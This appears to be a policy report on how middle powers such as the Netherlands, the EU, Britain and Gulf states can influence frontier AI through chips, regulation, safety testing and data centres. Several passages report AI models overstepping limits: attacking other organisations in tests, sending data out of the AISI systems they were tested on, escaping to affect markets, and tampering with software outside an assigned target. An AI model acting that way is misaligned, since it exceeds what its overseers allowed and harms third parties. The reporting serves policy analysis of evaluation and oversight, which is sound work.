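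China and the Netherlands agreed in July 2026 to encourage the companies to settle their dispute, according to Wang's *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (2026). On November 11, the court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering in Nexperia's daily business and to withdraw certain claims in China, according to Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026). Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports that penalties could reach €300 million, but Wingtech says the ruling has no legal effect in China. The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to buy a stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

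The Dutch government could quickly take control of the headquarters, but it couldn't make the Chinese factory ship anything. China has the largest share of the world's chip assembly and testing, at 30 percent, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). Many other chip companies could therefore face the same problem. AI processors are less vulnerable to this sort of retaliation because TSMC packages most of them in Taiwan.

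### Why do these governments restrict China but not the United States?

The United States helps defend all of these places. It has about 28,500 troops in South Korea and more than 50,000 in Japan, and the Netherlands and Germany belong to NATO. Taiwan has no defence treaty with the United States but buys most of its weapons there. A Taiwanese government that cut off American AI companies would risk losing the help it would need most if China attacked. Japan and Taiwan also have their own reasons to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military.

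Taiwan and South Korea also have a financial reason not to restrict sales to the United States. North American customers provide about three-quarters of TSMC's revenue, while Chinese customers provide less than a tenth. SK Hynix also earns most of its money from American customers. This reason is weaker for the Netherlands, because ASML sells more machines to China than to the United States. But many of ASML's machines in Taiwan and South Korea make chips for American companies, so a Dutch restriction on the American AI industry would also hurt ASML's large customers in those two countries.

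These countries also need American goods to make their own products. ASML's EUV light sources come from its subsidiary in San Diego, chip designers rely on American software, and TSMC's plants use American machines for etching and inspection. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that TSMC's reliance on equipment from the United States and its allies puts it within the American sphere of influence. Defense Priorities thinks China couldn't keep Taiwan's plants running if it captured them, because it can't replace those supplies. Taiwan would have a similar problem if it banned chip exports and Washington responded by withholding spare parts.

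But the United States depends on other countries too. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) says that self-sufficiency in chips is unrealistic for the United States, and Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues that it couldn't secure its AI supply chain without Taiwan. IO+ cites critics who say the Dutch government has let Washington push it around even though ASML is Europe's strongest source of geopolitical leverage. The Dutch could probably use that leverage to win exemptions for ASML more easily than to change how American companies develop AI, because Washington would lose little by granting an exemption.

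Taiwan has long insisted that TSMC use its newest manufacturing technology at home first, and officials said in late 2025 that the company's overseas plants, including those in the United States, should stay two generations behind. American companies can still buy the newest chips, but only from Taiwan, which gives Washington a continuing reason to defend the island.

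## Can the European Union, France and Germany set terms for AI companies?

The European Union can set conditions for every company that offers an AI model to its 450 million people, wherever the company is based. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents, test models, fine developers and take a model off the European market, though so far it has mostly asked questions. It can't order an American company to stop training a model or to keep selling one in Europe.

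### What does the AI Act require?

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on the model what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. They must tell the European Commission that they are developing such a model, test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The risks are large-scale harms, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 operations,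 which 10,000 H100 chips can perform in about a month. A provider can argue that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can apply the extra duties to a smaller model that is just as capable.

Publishing a model's weights doesn't remove these duties. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that open models can be exempt from some documentation duties unless they carry systemic risk, but that the copyright duties always apply. This matters most for Chinese developers, but one with no European assets could ignore a fine, and an order to withdraw its model wouldn't affect copies already downloaded. The Commission's guidelines partly address developers that exclude Europe from their licences, by making any company that builds such a model into a product for the European market take on the provider's duties.

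Most of the leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the EU published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't sign have to show it some other way. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. Meta refused to sign in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and the first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

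### How would a case run?

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, would probably start by talking to a developer it suspected of releasing a model without properly testing its ability to hack. The Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls such talks "a first tool of choice".

If the talks failed, the Commission could send a formal request for information under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission must state the request's purpose, set a deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers weren't enough, the Commission could evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It could demand access to the model through a programming interface, or to its source code, and could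 hire outside experts to do the evaluation.

If the tests raised serious concerns, the Commission could ask the company to reduce the risk. Article 93 of the EU's AI Act also lets the Commission restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model or recall it. The company could offer commitments instead, which the Commission could make binding.

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The company has a right to respond before the Commission decides, and can appeal the decision to the EU's Court of Justice.

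The €15 million limit matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A fine of that size would equal about a sixth of Zhipu's 2025 revenue.

For a large company, losing the European market would be worse than any fine. If the developer with a €20 billion turnover made a quarter of its sales in the EU, a complete ban would cost it €5 billion in sales a year, more than eight times the maximum fine.

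A case could take years. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X under another digital law in December 2023 and issued its first fine two years later. Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, so it could release four more during a case that long.

### What has the Commission enforced so far?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq dates them to August 29, but Mätzler gives August 24 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he probably saw the requests.

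One set of requests went to developers and covered security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. Some of the companies that received requests were Chinese, according to Arab48.

In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that it had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that she thought some of the industry's warnings about human extinction could be marketing, but that a company should not put a system on the market if it considers it very dangerous.

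The Commission may not have authority over these incidents. Some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models on the market, and the models involved were still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules don't apply during tests, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. A court might reject that reading, which would leave the Commission with much less power over models that companies use internally before release or never release.

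The AI Office also has few people for this work, with only 36 in the unit that evaluates models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit has help from a reporting tool for whistleblowers and a panel of 60 independent scientists, who can prompt an evaluation by warning of a systemic risk. But a team of this size would struggle to evaluate models from several large companies at once.

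By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined anyone or restricted any model under these rules. It has acted faster on sexual images. In January, it opened an investigation into X's Grok tool under the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, after manipulated sexual images spread on X. Since December 2, the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that fines under the ban can reach 7 percent of turnover, and that the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create such images on the day the ban took effect.

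### Do European rules change products elsewhere?

Companies sometimes follow European rules worldwide because running two versions of a product would cost more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". The EU's data-protection law is the usual example, since many companies rebuilt their data systems to comply and had no reason to keep a weaker version for other countries.

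Schwab and colleagues describe two opposing views on whether AI companies will apply European rules worldwide. One is that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe, which is cheap compared with training the model. The other is that the safety measures in the code of practice change the model itself, and that signatories would use the safer model everywhere because a separate, less safe one for other markets would cost more than it saved. Both views could be right about different duties. A training-data summary is easy to produce for one market, but a model that has learned to refuse requests for help with weapons will probably refuse them outside Europe too.

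Developers have often treated Europe separately. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones about five months after American ones, and OpenAI's video generator Sora arrived in the EU almost three months late. Meta's licence for Llama 4 doesn't let companies based in the EU use the model directly. These cases are weak evidence about the AI Act, because its duties for general-purpose models had not yet begun and Apple blamed a competition law for its delay. But the cases do show that companies will delay or withhold a product in Europe rather than change it for everyone.

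Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT in the country in 2023. OpenAI got the service back within a month by adding an age check and, only for Europeans, a way to object to the use of their data in training.

Leading developers publish safety documents worldwide that resemble those the code asks for, but this is only limited evidence of a Brussels effect. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks in 2023, before the AI Act became law, so the code partly formalized what they were already doing. It may still bring in companies such as xAI that had done less, and make it harder for the others to stop. The law alone hasn't made every company comply, since more than 30 had still not published training-data summaries a year after the duty to do so began.

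Some other middle powers have copied the structure of the European law, but not its requirement that developers evaluate their models. South Korea has passed a law with extra duties for riskier AI, and Brazil's Senate approved a bill that sorts AI systems by risk. Canada's government proposed changes to bring its bill closer to the European law, but the bill died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025. California regulates frontier developers, but Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison that found its law and the EU's define harms differently.

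### Who decides?

The European Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so neither France nor Germany can formally start or stop a case against OpenAI. They have more influence over what the law says, because laws the Commission proposes must be approved by both the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers vote.

Most EU laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Four states can block a law if they represent more than 35 percent of the population. France and Germany together have about 34 percent, so they need only two more countries, with a combined population of around six million, to block a law.

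France and Germany have used their influence to protect European companies. In late 2023, they and Italy opposed binding rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT and proposed that developers regulate themselves. The French developer Mistral had also lobbied for lighter rules. The final law kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest ones for the largest models.

In November 2025, France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. The EU went further in 2026 with a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package moved the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems inside regulated products such as medical devices. That is a delay of 16 months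 for most systems and a year for the rest. The amendments left the rules for general-purpose models in force and added the ban on sexual images.

The delay gives European companies more time to comply, but it also makes the EU a less convincing example for governments considering a similar law, because the EU postponed its own before the main duties took effect. Schwab and colleagues report that Anton Leicht, an analyst who has written about middle powers, considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. The Commission has to weigh every large fine against the chance of American retaliation.

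### Mistral, French electricity and German industry

Mistral is the only company in the EU that builds general-purpose models at anything like the scale of the leading Chinese developers. It trained Large 3, an open-weight model released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. These chips do arithmetic about as fast as H100s, and together they have about 4 percent of the estimated computing power of Huawei's Horinger data centre.

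Mistral also has little money by frontier standards. In September 2025, investors led by ASML put in €1.7 billion, less than a third of the cost of Horinger, and valued the company at €11.7 billion. Mistral has since expanded into renting out computing power and running other companies' models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) cites Mistral's growing reliance on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft's money and customers as a sign of how hard it is for a European developer to stay independent.

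France's government can give Mistral contracts and public investment, and can use its foreign investment controls to stop an American company from buying it. However, it can't provide a European substitute for Nvidia's chips.

Electricity is France's bigger advantage. Nuclear plants supply about two-thirds of its power, and in 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported. A one-gigawatt data centre running all year uses about 8.8 terawatt-hours, so those exports could in theory have supplied ten such centres. President Macron promoted this surplus at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where he announced €109 billion in planned investment, much of it foreign.

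Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that Europe will have almost 21 gigawatts of AI data centres by 2031, with 37 percent in France and 9 percent in Germany. The French data centres would total about 7.8 gigawatts and use 68 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, less than France's 2024 surplus. But France doesn't have that surplus every hour or every year. In 2022, corrosion closed so many reactors that the country became a net importer of electricity. The forecast assumes that companies will build most of the projects they have announced.

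Even if they do, Europe's share of the world's AI compute would barely change by 2031, because other regions are building too. The same forecast puts the share at around 5 percent now, 8 percent in 2028 and slightly above 5 percent in 2031. These figures cover the whole continent, including Britain and Norway. French control would also be incomplete. For example, a planned 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris is a joint project of a French state bank, Mistral, Nvidia and an investment fund from Abu Dhabi.

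Companies still want to build data centres in Germany, although it has no AI developer as prominent as Mistral and closed its last nuclear plants in 2023. Euronews' *Allemagne : près de 100 projets de centres de données pour l’IA* (2026) counts nearly 100 AI data-centre projects, including a new one in Leipzig. In 2025, Deutsche Telekom and Nvidia announced a €1 billion site in Munich with up to 10,000 chips for industrial customers.

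Germany's strength is its industry. Its car, machine and chemical companies have factory data that no American AI laboratory can collect from the internet. Brookings thinks robots and industrial systems are the most realistic opening for countries like Germany, because American companies are less dominant in those areas than in chatbots. It also warns that China is already formidable in them. Success would make German companies harder to replace as customers and partners, but it wouldn't give the German government control over how OpenAI trains its models.

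### Could gigafactories close the gap?

On July 30, 2026, the EU invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres that companies would build with public support. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and that together they would more than double the EU's AI compute. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the Commission hopes for at least €20 billion from private investors. *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (EuroHPC JU, 2026), from the EU body running the tender, says the public money will buy computing time, which gives each site a guaranteed first customer.

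Much less of the money is certain than the total suggests. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* gives the maximum EU contribution for each site:

| | Number of sites | First phase, per site | Second phase, per site | Total for all sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium sites | Up to 4 | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Large sites | Up to 3 | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

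The first phase therefore includes just €1 billion of EU money. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relies on another outlet's unnamed sources, says no more is available now. The other €4 billion depends on an EU budget for 2028 onwards that governments haven't agreed on. The article also says the public money covers only chips, so companies would have to pay for buildings, staff and electricity.

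Bidders have been slow to commit. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported in October that no bids had arrived and that the Commission had moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3. The Commission later gave bidders for the large sites until December 30, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. Bids for medium sites are due in February 2027. Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable" but said member states had asked for time to arrange their share of the money, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

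Companies often submit large bids at the last minute, so the lack of early bids doesn't mean that nobody is interested. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes several groups preparing to bid, including one with the French telecoms companies Orange and Iliad and another led by Spain's Telefónica. Deutsche Telekom was considering a bid but had doubts about the economics. Those doubts could be awkward for the German government, which wants at least one of the sites in Germany, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026).

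If each of the seven sites opened with 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's GB200, together they would have the computing power of about 1.75 million H100s, less than a month of Nvidia's expected output for 2026. If companies sign contracts in 2027 as planned, the sites could open as late as mid-2029, when American developers will probably have far more compute than they do now.

The gigafactories would also depend on American chip suppliers. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help bidders get chips, but the US government could still restrict exports. A gigafactory would give the EU some control over who uses the chips once they arrive, but it would not secure their supply.

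### Is access to the European market enough?

Brookings argues that "regulation without independent capability is dependence management". It cites a US export-control directive from June 2026 that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the US government lifted the controls. European law couldn't have restored access, because the AI Act sets conditions for selling a model but doesn't oblige anyone to sell it.

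The counterargument is that American developers need customers too. They are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and would find it hard to give up one of the world's richest markets. Brookings itself acknowledges that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave. On this view, the EU can make developers test their frontier models without building one of its own, just as a country without a car industry can require seat belts.

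The seat-belt comparison works best when AI customers can switch to another model, as car buyers can switch to another car. Suppose the Commission found that a popular model was dangerously good at helping users attack power grids, and its developer refused to fix it. If European hospitals and software companies could move to a safe model six months behind it, withdrawing the first one would be inconvenient. If they had no alternative, the developer would know that the Commission would hesitate to withdraw it.

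Europe's AI capability and its market power therefore support each other, even if its models aren't at the frontier. A good Mistral model, or a safe open-weight model from elsewhere, would make a European threat to withdraw an American model from the market more believable, as long as Europe had enough chips to run the replacement. The gigafactories may be more useful for this than for training. Fakti.bg reports that the tender requires an even split between training and running models, but that industry experts put demand at about 30 percent for training and 70 percent for running them. Letting the sites devote more of their capacity to running models could make them easier to finance and give European customers a better fallback.

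Market access gives the EU the least influence over models that companies never sell. A developer could keep its most capable model inside its laboratory and use it to speed up research. The Commission would then have no sales of that model to block. According to one of its officials, the rules might not apply until the model had escaped and affected the European market.

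## What power does the British government have over frontier AI?

Google DeepMind, a leading frontier developer, has its headquarters in London. No other middle power hosts a developer so close to the frontier, and British ministers have authority over DeepMind's offices and staff. But the American company Alphabet owns it, and Google's data centres, most of them abroad, provide its computing power. Britain also has the chip designer Arm and the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release when developers agree.

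### What could ministers require of Google DeepMind?

Existing British law regulates much of what Google does. In October 2025, for example, the competition regulator gave itself the power to set special rules for Google's search business, including its AI summaries. But existing law doesn't limit what models the company can train, and neither competition law nor data-protection law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

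The National Security and Investment Act is stronger, but it covers only changes of ownership or control. Anyone who wants to buy more than 25 percent of a company that does certain kinds of AI work must get approval first, and ministers can block a deal that threatens national security. In November 2022, they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell at least 86 percent of a chip plant in Wales. But ministers can't use the Act to undo Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, because it applies only to deals completed since November 12, 2020.

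The Act also applies to technology. In July 2022, ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Beijing company, and they could review a sale of DeepMind's code or model weights in the same way. A transfer within Alphabet would be a harder case, because the parent company presumably already has the right to use what DeepMind makes.

| Power | What ministers could do | If the chips are abroad | If the researchers are abroad too |
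|---|---|---|---|
| National Security and Investment Act | Block or set conditions on a sale of the company or its technology | Still applies to the British company | Applies only if there is a link to activity in Britain |
| Export controls | Require a licence to send listed technology abroad | Little effect on weights that were never in Britain | Almost no effect |
| Emergency regulations | Give temporary orders | Could stop staff in London | Almost no effect |
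| A new law on frontier AI | Require tests or forbid training | Could bind staff in London | Could restrict sales in Britain |

Ministers could add model weights to the export-control list without a new Act of Parliament. In an emergency, they could issue regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but these lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament doesn't approve them. Governments have been reluctant to use this emergency power and didn't use it even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

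If Parliament banned training models above a certain size, DeepMind's London staff would have to stop, but Google could ask its Californian staff to continue on American chips. Google merged its own AI research group, Google Brain, into DeepMind in 2023, so it has people in the United States who could take over. Losing the London researchers would still slow Google down, possibly for many months. If Google had already moved them abroad, Britain could only threaten to block sales in a market of 70 million people, less than a sixth the size of the EU's.

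### Could Britain use Arm's chip designs?

Arm, based in Cambridge, designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies. Nvidia, Amazon and Google use Arm technology in some of the general-purpose processors that work alongside their AI chips. The AI chips do most of the arithmetic, and their main circuits aren't Arm designs.

The Japanese company SoftBank bought Arm in 2016, before the National Security and Investment Act applied, but ministers could use the Act to review a sale to a new owner. After Nvidia agreed to buy Arm in 2020, the British government ordered an in-depth investigation on competition and security grounds. American regulators sued to stop the deal, and Nvidia gave up in February 2022.

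Britain can also refuse export licences for some of Arm's designs. The Financial Times reported in December 2022 that Arm had not sold its most advanced server designs to Alibaba because it expected the British and American governments to refuse licences.

If Britain stopped Arm from licensing new designs to American companies, it would do less damage than a Dutch ban on EUV machines. Customers already have Arm's current designs, and Nvidia also sells AI systems that use Intel processors. Adapting software and servers would take time, but AI chip production could continue. Arm also has engineers in Texas, so it, like Alphabet, could respond to British restrictions by moving work to the United States.

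### How does the AI Security Institute test a model?

AISI is a research organisation within the government's science department. It began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the technology trade group techUK, reports that the October 2026 Budget gave it another £120 million. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* calls it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world.

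The institute has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The government signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025, but these are statements of intent that a court couldn't enforce. DeepMind's location doesn't guarantee early access either. TIME reported in August 2025 that DeepMind had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing it, though the company shared Gemini 3 before release, according to a parliamentary question from January 2026.

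When AISI tests a model before release, the developer usually gives it access to a nearly finished version. AISI's researchers run the model through standard tasks and may also try to get around its safeguards. They then send their findings to the developer, which decides what to change and whether to release the model. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*, a law firm's explainer, notes that AISI has used the same cyber tests since 2023, so it can compare new models directly with older ones.

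Some tests deliberately remove protections to find out what a model can do. One such test went wrong in July 2026, producing the ten runs with unsanctioned actions that Schwab and colleagues cite. According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, these runs were among 122 attempts by several models at a single cyber challenge, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. The institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour.

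### What did its 2026 tests find?

In April, AISI published tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The model solved 73 percent of expert-level exercises in breaking into deliberately flawed systems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It was also the first model to complete the 32-step attack on a simulated company network that was later used to test Kimi K3, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result doesn't show that Mythos could take over a well-protected company's network.

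The AI Security Institute later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts. The improvement could easily be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 45 percent would succeed three times or fewer in about a quarter of ten-attempt tests and six times or more in another quarter. The newer version also completed a second simulation in three of ten attempts, which is stronger evidence of progress because no model had solved that simulation before. The developer could therefore make a model more capable after the institute had tested it, without giving it a new name.

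Another model soon performed about as well as Mythos. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4 percent on the institute's expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview. The full set has only 95 tasks, so the gap is fewer than three tasks, which is too small to show which model was better.

The institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra would stay within its instructions, using a simulation with OpenAI's cyber filters turned off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that Astra tampered with software outside its assigned target, without being asked, in 29.2 percent of runs. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent of runs.

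Astra looked safer than Sol in a separate, broader simulation described in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra produced 34 serious warnings across 54,218 tasks, while Sol produced 73. A developer that relied only on this simulation could have missed the problem the British test found. But the British test doesn't show how often the public version would behave this way with its filters on.

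Companies have changed their safeguards because of AISI's work. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had fixed weaknesses its testers found, and Anthropic said the findings had led it to restructure part of its protection against misuse. It is less clear whether a finding has ever changed a release decision. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners when it announced the model, before AISI published its results. The testers had early access, so they may have influenced that decision privately, but this is hard to confirm because ministers say they won't give a running commentary on tests.

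### Does expertise give Britain influence?

AISI's early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the best example of what expertise can do for Britain. Anthropic shut out the EU, whose market is much larger. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* quotes the Cambridge researcher Harry Law, who said the British institute had "a proven track record" while the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity". However, the European Commission's enforcement powers had not yet begun, so this wasn't a fair test of expertise against legal power.

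Britain's technical work also helps other governments. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, evaluators in the United States and several other countries use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Whoever maintains the standard tools can influence which dangers people test for, even without seeing every new model first.

But developers can stop sharing models at any time. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, without giving AISI access, though it gave access to similar American organisations, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI hadn't lost access to every frontier model, since it had tested GPT-6 Astra before that model's release.

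Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that an American official said the US government wanted time to secure its own systems first. The White House withdrew the request 17 days after it became public. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a Telegraph report that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change.

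The reversal suggests that Washington saw some value in British testing, or at least little harm in it. But the White House needed only a request, not a law, to threaten the institute's main source of influence, and it could do so again. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that a 2026 presidential order plans for the US government to see certain models before any other trusted partner. If the American review lasted until just before release, the British institute would have little time to find problems.

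AISI can test open-weight models without permission, and it can test other models once they are on sale. It can then warn the public about any problems, but too late for the developer to fix them before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access by helping British companies become certified AI testers. That could create a useful industry, but those companies would also need developers' cooperation to test unreleased models.

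### Will Britain pass a frontier AI law?

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 7, 2026, listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

The government has since looked to a cybersecurity bill instead. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers are considering how to use the bill to ensure that serious AI incidents and near misses are identified and reported. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but he asked developers to hold back systems they can't control rather than proposing a law requiring it.

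Pressure for stronger rules grew in November after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Prime Minister Andy Burnham believes used AI. AISI also warned him in a letter that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, though IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that the institute was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his response, including a new ministerial committee on AI and a promise to pass the cybersecurity bill.

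That bill would bring data centres under cybersecurity rules and require operators to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would not, as Downing Street describes it, give AISI the right to test a model or stop its release. Burnham wants developers to be open about risks and let independent experts check their work, but he is seeking this through international agreement.

### Can Britain build its own computing power?

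Britain's public computing plans are small by frontier standards. Isambard-AI, a government-funded supercomputer that fully opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as powerful as an H100. In 2025, the government planned to increase public AI computing capacity to twenty times that of Isambard-AI by 2030. That would be about 109,000 H100-equivalents, less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone used at the end of 2025.

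The October 2026 Budget does little to change this. techUK counts £140 million for British AI companies and related research, which it calls "modest by global AI investment standards". The Budget also includes up to £20 million for a chip-design academy. A new biosecurity programme will receive up to £200 million in credits and model access from OpenAI and Anthropic, so even some of Britain's safety work will depend on American developers.

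The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports the journalist Tom Ough's view that Britain could narrow the gap with the United States and China by building on open-weight models and massively expanding its data centres. The planned public computing capacity could be enough to adapt such models and run them for essential services, which would make losing access to American models less damaging, but it would be far too small to train new frontier models.

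## What power do governments gain by hosting data centres?

Governments with land, money or spare electricity can invite foreign companies to put AI chips in their countries. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have made this a national strategy, and Malaysia has become a major host largely because it is next to crowded Singapore. A host can tax a data centre, inspect it or cut off its power. But it usually doesn't control the models that run there, and it needs American permission to get more of the best chips.

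### Why do AI companies build abroad?

The main attraction is speed, because a year's delay would cost the owner of a 100-megawatt American data centre over $500 million in the Carnegie Endowment's model. The model, from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), compares costs and revenues over twelve years in ten countries. The American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. Doubling the price of electricity reduces that by $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks reduces it by $338 million. The site would earn nearly $200 million a month, or over $2 billion a year, but a year's delay costs much less than that because most of the revenue arrives later instead of disappearing.

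The model ranks the UAE first and the United States second, with the data centre worth about 3.5 percent more in the UAE. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. Emirati officials can order state-owned utilities to serve a data centre first, whereas an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators and local governments. However, these estimates are too rough for a two-month difference to mean much, and the ranking doesn't account for the Iran war.

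Analysts disagree about whether cheap energy is another of the Gulf's advantages. Soliman (2026), of the Middle East Institute in Washington, says the region has the cheapest and most abundant energy in the world. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) cites a researcher who found that energy costs more in the UAE than in the United States. Energy prices matter less than this dispute suggests, because under Carnegie's main assumptions an American AI data centre spends less than 5 percent of its revenue on electricity.

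Soliman also argues that the Gulf is well placed to serve South Asia. A signal takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 from the American east coast. The shorter delay would help with live translation or robots, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues say such delays don't matter much for most current uses of AI. Epoch AI suggests that companies may also plan Gulf data centres to win over the region's rich investors.

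### How much have the Gulf states built?

The UAE's largest project is the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that TRG counted as if it already existed. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, leads the project. The campus's first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

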